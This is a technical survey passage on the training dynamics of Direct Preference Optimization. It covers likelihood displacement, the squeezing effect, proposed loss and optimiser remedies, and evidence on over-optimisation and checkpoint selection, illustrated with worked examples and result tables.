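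Displacement also occurs when the labels are right. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) built pairs from a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and each preferred solution reached the known correct answer. Standard DPO still lowered the log-probability of the preferred solutions.

For an isolated pair, flipping the label may cause displacement or prevent it, because the gradient condition can hold for only one of the two possible labels. In a larger dataset, flips can create conflicts, where the preferred response to one prompt is the rejected response to another. Razin and colleagues show that, for one-token responses, a preferred response with such a conflict usually loses probability. A pair with no conflicting label can also lower a preferred response's probability if it moves probability towards a third response.

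### Losses that hold up the preferred response

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response. Pang and colleagues use

−log σ(m) − α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|,

where |y_w| is the response's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the added term. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets this as minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of preferred responses above a floor.

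Pang and colleagues tested the term on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Llama-2-70B-Chat. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and formed about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The first round of training gave these accuracies:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after SFT on the preferred solutions | 60.3% |
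| DPO with the supervised term, α = 1 | 73.1% |

The combination performed better than either part alone, and doing SFT first did not make the added term unnecessary. Training with the term raised the log-probability of preferred solutions and lowered that of rejected ones, whereas SFT alone raised both. Three more rounds, each with new pairs from the latest model, brought accuracy to 81.6%.

These labels were checked against known answers, so the result does not show how the supervised term behaves with noisy data. If a label is flipped, the term makes the worse response more likely. Its relative influence also grows during training, because α stays fixed while DPO's weight shrinks. For a 100-token response with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the supervised term's coefficient on the gradient of log π(y_w | x) is 0.01, while DPO's falls from 0.05 at m = 0 to 0.005 at m = 3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns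 that the supervised term can dominate in this way and increase the risk of overfitting.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. Its loss is

−log σ(m − βλ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)))),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the preferred response's log-probability high relative to the reference model's. In the opening example, with λ = 5, probabilities of 10% and 1% now give a loss of 0.87, which is worse than the starting value of 0.69. Probabilities of 50% and 5% still give 0.58. The loss does not rule out displacement, however. At λ = 5, it still falls if the rejected response loses more than six times as much log-probability as the preferred one.

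DPO-Shift instead weakens the push against the rejected response. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − f · β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

All three remedies make the condition for displacement harder to meet. For a single pair, the formulas imply that the preferred response loses probability only under these conditions:

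| Loss | Preferred response falls if g_w · g_l exceeds |
|---|---|
| DPO | ‖g_w‖² |
| DPO with a supervised term | (1 + α / (\|y_w\| · βσ(−m))) · ‖g_w‖² |
| DPO-Positive, below the reference probability | (1 + λ) · ‖g_w‖² |
| DPO-Shift | ‖g_w‖² / f |

Yang and colleagues prove that, after one training step, DPO-Shift leaves the preferred response more likely than DPO does if the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses point in broadly the same direction. This condition held for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3-8B. However, DPO-Shift usually gives a smaller margin than DPO, and low values of f also made the model worse at ordering test pairs. At f = 1.05, which strengthens the push against rejected responses, the model soon produced unreadable text.

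The evidence that DPO-Shift improves output is modest. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each of two models. On MT-Bench, seven settings beat DPO with Llama 3-8B and three did with Qwen 2-7B. The best setting scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51 on Llama and 7.04 against 6.88 on Qwen, but choosing the best of 16 exaggerates the benefit. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when f was close to 1, but the judge saw a reference answer and was told to reward closeness to it. Perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5 for DPO-Shift and 19.0 for DPO. Because perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of those responses, this confirms that displacement was smaller but does not show that the output was better.

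Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty that discourages changes in the pair's total probability. It is based on the squared logarithm of the ratio between the total after training and the total before it, using length-normalised probabilities. In the opening example, the squared logarithm is 2.9 if the total falls from 60% to 11%, but only 0.008 if it falls to 55%. They report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method also length-normalises the DPO loss, which may account for part of the gain.

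### When a fall is expected

Some loss of probability may be a normal result of training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q∗*, start from the definition of KL divergence. For responses drawn from the reference model,

average of β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The left side is the average implicit reward. It is zero before training and negative once the trained model differs from the reference model, whether or not the model has improved. For example, if the reference model gives a good and a bad response 50% probability each, and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61. Their average under the reference model is −0.51.

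In this example the good response gains probability because the average covers both responses. But developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses. If that SFT succeeds completely, the preferred responses are distributed exactly like samples from the reference model, so the average in the formula is an average over preferred responses. Their log-probability must then fall on average, because any change to a model that already matches their distribution perfectly makes the match worse.

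When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit rewards showed little clear trend, and those of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

The argument explains why a fall in probability need not signal failure, but it does not show that any particular fall is harmless. It depends on the preferred responses matching the reference model's distribution, which is unlikely when a developer combines an existing model with a public dataset. It also cannot explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues found without SFT. Most importantly, the formula gives the average fall but does not identify which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that moving probability from all recorded responses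 to extrapolated ones could cause overfitting.

Other evidence suggests that many of these falls are harmless. *AIPO* (2024) reports better performance from a DPO variant even though the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that making better responses more likely did not consistently raise win rates, and that the models with the highest likelihood for better responses and the lowest for worse ones did not perform best. A remedy for these falls can therefore raise the probability of preferred responses too far.

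Im and colleagues offer a token-level explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the most affected token in a response typically lost about 10. One such loss makes the response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token's probability is unchanged. The model may have learned to replace one word with a better one, or it may have turned a refusal into compliance. The response's total log-probability would fall in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining what the model now writes instead.

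## Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities over all possible responses add up to one, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, some other response must become more likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that the lost probability goes to the outputs that were already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. This effect concerns which outputs gain probability. It can happen without likelihood displacement if the preferred response is already the model's most likely output, although some papers treat the two terms as synonyms.

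### Pushing down one token of three

Suppose a model has three candidates for the next token, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Write p for the vector of probabilities and e_y for a vector with 1 at token y and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is e_y − p, so a downward push of size s on token y adds

s · (p − e_y)

to the logits. With s = 2 and the third token as the target, the third logit falls by 1.9. The other two logits rise, but by different amounts, because the term p lifts each logit in proportion to its token's current probability. The first rises by 1.6 and the second by only 0.3. After renormalising, the probabilities are 0.950, 0.049 and 0.002. The second token has lost two thirds of its probability, although the update did not target it.

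The table applies the same step size to other targets.

| Update | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Push down the first | 0.675 | 0.255 | 0.070 |
| Push down the second | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Push down the third | 0.950 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Push down the third and push up the second | 0.418 | 0.579 | 0.004 |

Ren and Sutherland prove that, when only the output layer trains, a downward push always lowers the target token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others all gain equally, but if one token dominates, as often happens in a trained language model, nearly all the rest lose probability.

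### When the upward push cancels the squeeze

DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the last row of the table, the upward push on the second token adds 2 · (e₂ − p) to the logits, and the downward push on the third adds 2 · (p − e₃). The two p terms cancel, leaving 2 · (e₂ − e₃), so the first logit no longer moves. The second token's probability rises to 0.58.

This cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same context, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. Ren and Sutherland's decomposition of a training step shows what happens otherwise. Let c be any context whose predictions are of interest, and let c_w and c_l be contexts within the preferred and rejected responses, where the recorded next tokens are w and l. For a small learning rate η, one DPO step changes the log-probabilities at c by approximately

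Δ log π(· | c) = −η · A(c) · [K(c, c_w) · G_w − K(c, c_l) · G_l],

summed over the positions in the two responses, where

G_w = βσ(−m) · (π(· | c_w) − e_w) and G_l = βσ(−m) · (π(· | c_l) − e_l).

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the three factors plain names:

- **G is the prediction gap**, the difference between the model's prediction and the recorded token. It sets the direction and strength of the push.
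- **K is the similarity** between two contexts, calculated from the gradients of their logits. It determines how far training on one context changes the logits in another.
- **A is the normalisation**. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by probability, so that the new probabilities still add up to one.

If c_w and c_l are the same context, the two K factors are equal and the predictions inside G_w and G_l cancel. For example, suppose the preferred response is "Take the train because it is faster" and the rejected response is "Take the bus because it is cheaper". The pushes on "Take the" cancel. At "train" and "bus" the context is still shared, so the p terms cancel as in the table. After that, every context differs. Training pushes "because" up after "Take the train" and down after "Take the bus", and the model may predict different distributions at the two points. No upward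 push therefore exactly cancels the downward one, which also affects other contexts through shared weights.

Shared representations can cause problems even at the first token where the two responses differ. When the hidden layers are also trained, an update meant to make one token more likely can, through K, make other tokens more likely. This happened in the runs where the model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never" and "Yes" became more likely.

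Ren and Sutherland agree with Razin and colleagues that the upward push cancels the effect when the contexts are identical, but they expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work. Their proof covers only an isolated downward push, so the evidence for squeezing in real DPO training is experimental.

### Tracking what gains and what loses

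Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text during training, including both responses in the pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, preferred responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random words.

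The order of the curves matched the decomposition. Rejected responses lost probability faster than their rephrasings, and preferred responses lost it more slowly than theirs. The rephrasings were not in the training data, so DPO affected them only through their similarity to responses that were. Even so, rephrasings of preferred responses lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones. But nearly all the tracked text eventually lost probability, including text unrelated to either response.

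The model's most likely next tokens gained probability during DPO. Their log-probability, summed over every position in each preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Over 100 tokens, that would raise the typical probability of the top token from 32% to 53%. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports how log-probabilities changed when Pythia-410M was trained on Anthropic's dialogues. They fell by 11.9 for preferred responses, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones, but rose by 5.9 for the most likely output. On the same data, the drop for preferred responses was 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so model size alone does not determine how large the drop is.

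### Repetitive output and "model collapse"

Squeezing strengthens whatever tendencies the model had before DPO, even when the most likely next tokens do not form a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some repetitive output. As the distribution at each step becomes more peaked, sampling departs less often from the most likely continuation. If that continuation repeats an earlier phrase, the model is less likely to break out of the loop. They show examples of repetitive responses after DPO but do not count them, so the evidence that predictions become more peaked is stronger than the evidence that this causes repetition.

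This collapse differs from what researchers usually call "model collapse", in which models trained on text from earlier models lose rare content over several generations. Squeezing needs no generated data and can occur in a single DPO run on human-written responses. However, the two could reinforce each other. Ren and Sutherland warn that repeatedly training a model on its own responses could amplify the biases that squeezing has strengthened.

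### Unlikely rejected responses and flipped labels

Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already very unlikely. If the three starting probabilities are changed to 0.80, 0.19999 and 0.00001, pushing down the third token with the same step size of 2 lowers the second token's probability from 0.20 to 0.07, even though the third token has almost no probability to lose. This happens because the p term in the update hardly depends on how likely the target is. By contrast, pushing down the most likely token spreads its probability over the alternatives, as the second row of the table shows.

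Ren and Sutherland demonstrated the difference with a 50-class classifier that gave higher probability to classes 5 to 11. When they pushed down the probability of class 11, the most likely class, it moved to others in that group, mainly 6, 9 and 10. When they instead pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, class 11 gained probability and even classes 6, 9 and 10 lost much of theirs.

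Off-policy rejected responses resemble class 42, because another model or a person wrote them and the model being trained may assign them very low probability. On-policy responses usually start out more likely, which is one proposed reason why fresh samples help. DPO's weight σ(−m) does not reduce the update just because a response is unlikely, since it depends on how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved from those under the reference model.

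Longer SFT on preferred responses can make this worse. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, and the tracked responses lost probability faster after ten epochs than after one. They attribute the faster loss to a more peaked starting distribution in which rejected responses are less likely.

When a label is flipped, training pushes down the good response. Suppose the three tokens are a stock answer (0.80), a good answer (0.15) and a bad answer (0.05). If the upward and downward pushes act in the same context, a flipped label lowers the good answer to 0.02 and raises the bad one to 0.31, so the model learns the error. If the downward push acts alone, the good answer falls to 0.007 and the bad one to 0.014, while the stock answer rises to 0.98. With a correct label, the downward push alone would have lowered the good answer only to 0.049.

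Flipped labels can therefore make the model favour its stock answer as well as the wrong one. Rewordings of the good answer would also lose probability because they are similar to it. This is an inference from the update rule, as Ren and Sutherland did not test flipped labels.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected responses in SFT. This looks counterproductive, but it makes those responses more likely before DPO pushes them down, so the push no longer lands on a very unlikely output. They tested it on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two epochs of SFT followed by identical DPO training. Two judges compared the results with those of the usual pipeline on up to 1,000 test prompts:

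| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected, and better after it. The most likely next tokens also gained less probability than in the usual pipeline. The comparison left out degenerate responses, so the win rates do not measure how well the remedy prevents repetition. The new SFT stage also used twice as many responses, which may account for some of the gain.

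Later results are mixed. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*'s tests on Pythia-410M, preferred responses lost 12.2 with the extra SFT and 11.9 without it, although unrelated responses lost less with it. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried the extra SFT before an iterative form of DPO. Llama-3-8B improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 33.8% to 51.4% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 46.9% to 33.5% on Arena-Hard.

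### Weakening the downward push on near-ties

Other remedies change DPO itself. MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by the gap between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − Δ · β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))),

where Δ = r_w − r_l lies between 0 and 1. This is DPO-Shift with a different factor for each pair. A gap of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a small gap nearly removes the direct push on the rejected response.

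Lan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two correct solutions to a question about printing speed, which the reward model scored at 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred solution from −14 to −122 and that of the rejected one from −43 to −443. With MaPPO, the log-probability of the preferred solution rose to −10, but that of the rejected one still fell to −321, presumably because of training on other pairs, since the reward gap Δ for this pair was only 0.04.

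They then checked how often both responses in a held-out pair lost log-probability per token:

| Reward gap | DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 75.9% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 55.4% | 15.5% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6.5% | 4.4% |

This links the loss of probability to near-ties more directly than most other evidence does. Lan and colleagues call these figures squeezing rates, but the figures do not show which outputs gained probability. Near-tied responses may also be more similar in wording, which could contribute to the pattern.

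MaPPO also improved Qwen2.5-7B's output compared with DPO, raising the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 38.2% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 45.5% to 59.2%. The advantage was smaller in direct comparisons with DPO, where MaPPO's win rate was 52.9% when judged by GPT-4.1 and 59.4% when judged by human raters. For each prompt, Lan and colleagues had sampled eight responses from the starting model and paired the best with the worst according to the reward model. The tests therefore used on-policy data, where squeezing should be mildest, and labels that always agreed with the reward model used to calculate Δ.

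With MaPPO, the model can still fit an arbitrary label. At Δ = 0, the rejected response drops out of the loss, but training makes the recorded winner more likely, so the choice between two equally good responses determines which one the model imitates.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* needs no reward model. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g, calculated from the response's current probability:

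g = σ(α(s − τ)).

Here s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and the default settings are α = 50 and τ = 0.10. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1, 0.08 at s = 0.05 and 0.007 as s approaches zero. Fairly likely rejected responses therefore get ordinary DPO, and the downward push on them fades as they become unlikely. The gate also slows the growth of the margin inside the loss, so the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer.

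The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogues.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Preferred–rejected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

IPO and gated DPO reached the same gap between preferred and rejected responses, but unrelated responses lost far less probability with gated DPO. Preferred responses gained probability under gating in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. A second version of the gate, based on the rejected response's least likely tokens, did about as well. Its default settings never remove more than 56% of the push, so a moderate reduction may be enough.

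The evidence on output quality is limited. Judges favoured the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the test used only 30 prompts. The gate also doesn't depend on whether the label is correct. If a flipped label marks a good response as rejected, and the model gives that response high probability, the gate leaves the downward push on it at almost full strength.

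### Changing the optimiser instead of the loss

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change how training uses its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that most increases the loss. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which favours solutions where small changes in the weights do little harm. Doing this for the whole model nearly doubles the cost, so they move only the output layer W and minimise

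L(W + ρ · ∇_W L / ‖∇_W L‖, θ),

where L is the DPO loss and θ stands for all the other weights. This added only 2–3% to training time.

Their argument concerns the prediction gap, p − e_y. A downward push makes this gap grow, and it grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. For a direction with curvature λ, one ordinary step multiplies the gap by about 1 + aλ, where a depends on the learning rate and the size of the features. With the right sign of ρ, the factor becomes

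1 + a(λ − bλ²),

where b is proportional to the size of ρ. The correction grows with the square of the curvature, so it slows growth most where squeezing is strongest. Like Ren and Sutherland's proof, this analysis assumes fixed features and treats the downward push separately. Luo and colleagues also tracked real training runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, where the method raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the most likely responses from gaining.

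The improvements in output were mostly modest. On Anthropic's dialogues, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5%, and on Reddit summaries it rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 19.0% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard and from 13.1% to 13.9% on AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length. Luo and colleagues tried three values of ρ but kept DPO at its recommended settings, which favours their method somewhat. The results also depended on the choice of ρ. A value of 0.0001 gave the best results on both Pythia datasets, while 0.001 lowered the win rate on summaries to 29.9%, below plain DPO's.

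## Why quality can fall as training continues

A model can keep improving on its training objective while its output gets worse. Researchers first documented this over-optimisation in RLHF, where the language model learns to exploit errors in a separate reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality still rose and then fell, often before the model had seen every training pair once.

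### A peak early in the first pass

In one study, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With all three losses, win rates rose at first as the KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues.

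With weak regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates at their batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Preference training had not yet repeated any pairs, so repeated exposure to the same labels cannot explain the decline.

IPO, whose loss keeps margins bounded, stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and its quality declined less. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, although its loss also stops pushing margins up once they are large. Limiting how far the loss pushes each pair's margin is therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

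Quality also fell less in larger models. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. With IPO, the largest model's quality hardly fell at all. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the computing power to test a bigger one.

For each checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a sampled response predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much stronger predictor in the smallest model than in the other two, and a stronger one in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model learns simple features first when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. However, adding a length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that a model can exploit.

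### The shape of the decline

The curve that Rafailov and colleagues fitted comes from a 2023 study of RLHF by Gao, Schulman and Hilton:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the original study, R is the reward under a trusted "gold" reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used win rates instead. The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO.

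The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). As an invented example, let R be the gain in win rate in percentage points, with α = 20 and β = 10. The peak is then at d = e, or about 2.72:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 points |
| 2 | 4 | 26 points |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 27 points |
| 4 | 16 | 25 points |
| 6 | 36 | 12 points |
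| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak and falls steeply later. For any values of the constants, a model at half the peak distance has 85% of the maximum gain, while a model at twice the peak distance has 61%. On this curve, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not establish this exact formula. Developers also cannot use the formula to decide in advance when to stop training, because estimating α and β requires win rates from both sides of the peak.

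### Choosing a checkpoint

The metrics developers usually monitor during training did not show the decline. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either training loss or accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin). For IPO, they found a weak relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

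Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A positive margin does not guarantee a correct ranking. If the reference model's log-probabilities are −42 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one, a margin of 0.3 at β = 0.1 closes only three of the four units between them. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

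They found that this ranking accuracy rose with win rate while the model was near the reference model, but the two moved in opposite directions once it was far away. A developer who relies on ranking accuracy at that stage could therefore miss a fall in win rate. The two measures could also show no overall relationship if early and late checkpoints are pooled, which may partly explain the results of the summarisation runs.

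Choosing a checkpoint therefore requires evaluating generated text. A developer can save several checkpoints during the first epoch, sample responses to held-out prompts from each, and have a judge compare the responses. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so this test usually can't separate several checkpoints near the peak. The shape of the fitted curve is a reason to choose the earliest of these.

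The judge can also be biased. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose checkpoints for their chat models by a reward model's score on about 470 held-out prompts. They adjusted the score for length because the reward model favoured long answers.

### Many models fit the same pairs

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how few constraints the preference pairs place on the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token responses, but 92,000 pairs constrain at most 92,000 differences between log-ratios. Many models therefore have the same loss, as in the three-response example for IPO, including some that mostly produce responses that appear in none of the pairs.

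A small experiment shows this happening with a single clean label. Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible sequences. After supervised fine-tuning on three sequences, they trained the network on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, mostly to a few of them. The preferred sequence often lost probability, although this varied between repeated DPO runs.

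They also offer a token-level explanation, which they did not test directly. DPO's probabilities imply a value for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow the preceding text in the data. The value of a partial response combines the values of all its possible continuations. When β is small, the result is close to the highest of these values, so overestimating the value of one unseen token can raise the value of every partial response that leads to it. This would explain why weakly regularised runs, which use a small β, decline sooner.

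### Coverage and the weakness of the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the pairs contain too little information to avoid over-optimisation or whether DPO uses that information badly. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how well samples from the reference model represent another model π:

C = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π.

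If π always gives the same response, C is one divided by the reference model's probability of that response. C is 2 if that probability is one half, and a million if it is one in a million. Rewards learned from reference samples are less reliable for models that the reference covers poorly, and the bound on the reward error grows with √C.

The KL penalty grows much more slowly. Between these two responses, the error bound rises about 700-fold but the KL divergence only 20-fold. A model can therefore move to rare responses, whose rewards are mostly guesswork, at a low price. The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to C, so Huang and colleagues add it to the penalty. This leads to chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which changes one part of the DPO loss. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), χPO uses

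z + log z.

The loss also clips the difference between the two responses at twice the maximum reward. The new term has little effect when z is small but dominates when z is large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best model under DPO's objective can make a response up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. Under χPO's objective, the limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor. χPO tightens the limit only on increases in likelihood, so both methods can still make a response e¹⁰ times less likely.

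### A bad guess about an unseen response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. In a version with ten pairs, the reference model gives a familiar answer half the time, two rare answers 5% of the time each, and a poor answer the rest of the time. Training starts with the information that one rare answer is excellent and the other worthless, but which is which can only be learned from the data. About 12% of the time, neither rare answer appears in any pair, so both possibilities fit the labels equally well.

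Suppose training then settles on the wrong one. At β = 0.1, their formulas give these probabilities:

| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Excellent rare answer | 1 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Worthless rare answer | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Poor answer | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

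DPO puts almost all the probability on a response that does not appear in the training data. The best response in the data loses most of its probability, so the example also shows likelihood displacement.

χPO's advantage here is lower risk. If training were equally likely to settle on either possibility, both methods would average a reward of about 0.5. DPO would do very well half the time and very badly the other half, while χPO would score either 0.62 or 0.36.

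### What chi-squared preference optimisation guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, χPO's average reward falls short of any comparison model's by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here C is the comparison model's coverage coefficient, n the number of pairs, R the maximum reward, V a limit on differences between implicit rewards, |Π| the number of models that training can choose from, and δ the chance that the bound fails. χPO can therefore produce a model that performs nearly as well as any model that the data cover well. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered model that training can choose, even if the best model is well covered.

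The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the model class contains the ideal model, and that training finds the best fit. Public datasets of other models' responses violate the first assumption. The bound above also requires choosing β based on C, which is unknown in practice; choosing β without using C replaces √C in the bound with C. The bound is too loose to predict a large network's performance. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind. This matters for data with circular preferences, which violate that assumption.

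They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not give the same protection in general. A model can therefore still over-optimise even if this term stops preferred responses from losing probability.

In their experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with three random seeds per setting and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
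|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At their best settings, the two methods gave almost the same result, with a difference within the margin of error. χPO tolerated poor settings better, which is useful when a developer can test only a few. It still lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at equal β somewhat favours χPO, because its extra term makes the same β restrain the model more strongly.

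### Fresh samples during training

Another way to address poor coverage is to label the current model's responses. Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that generated responses for DPO. They never updated it in the offline version and updated it after every training step in the online version. Under every update schedule, an answer checker labelled the mathematics responses and a reward model labelled the chat responses.

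| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |

Because the labeller was the same throughout, the gains must have come from the responses. On mathematics, the responses did not need to be completely fresh, since updating every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating at every step. The same interval made chat training unstable.

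The size of the chat gap may not carry over to ordinary offline training. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 epochs, while most offline DPO runs last one to three. The gap on Arena-Hard was also smaller with GPT-4o as the judge, at 12 points instead of 23.

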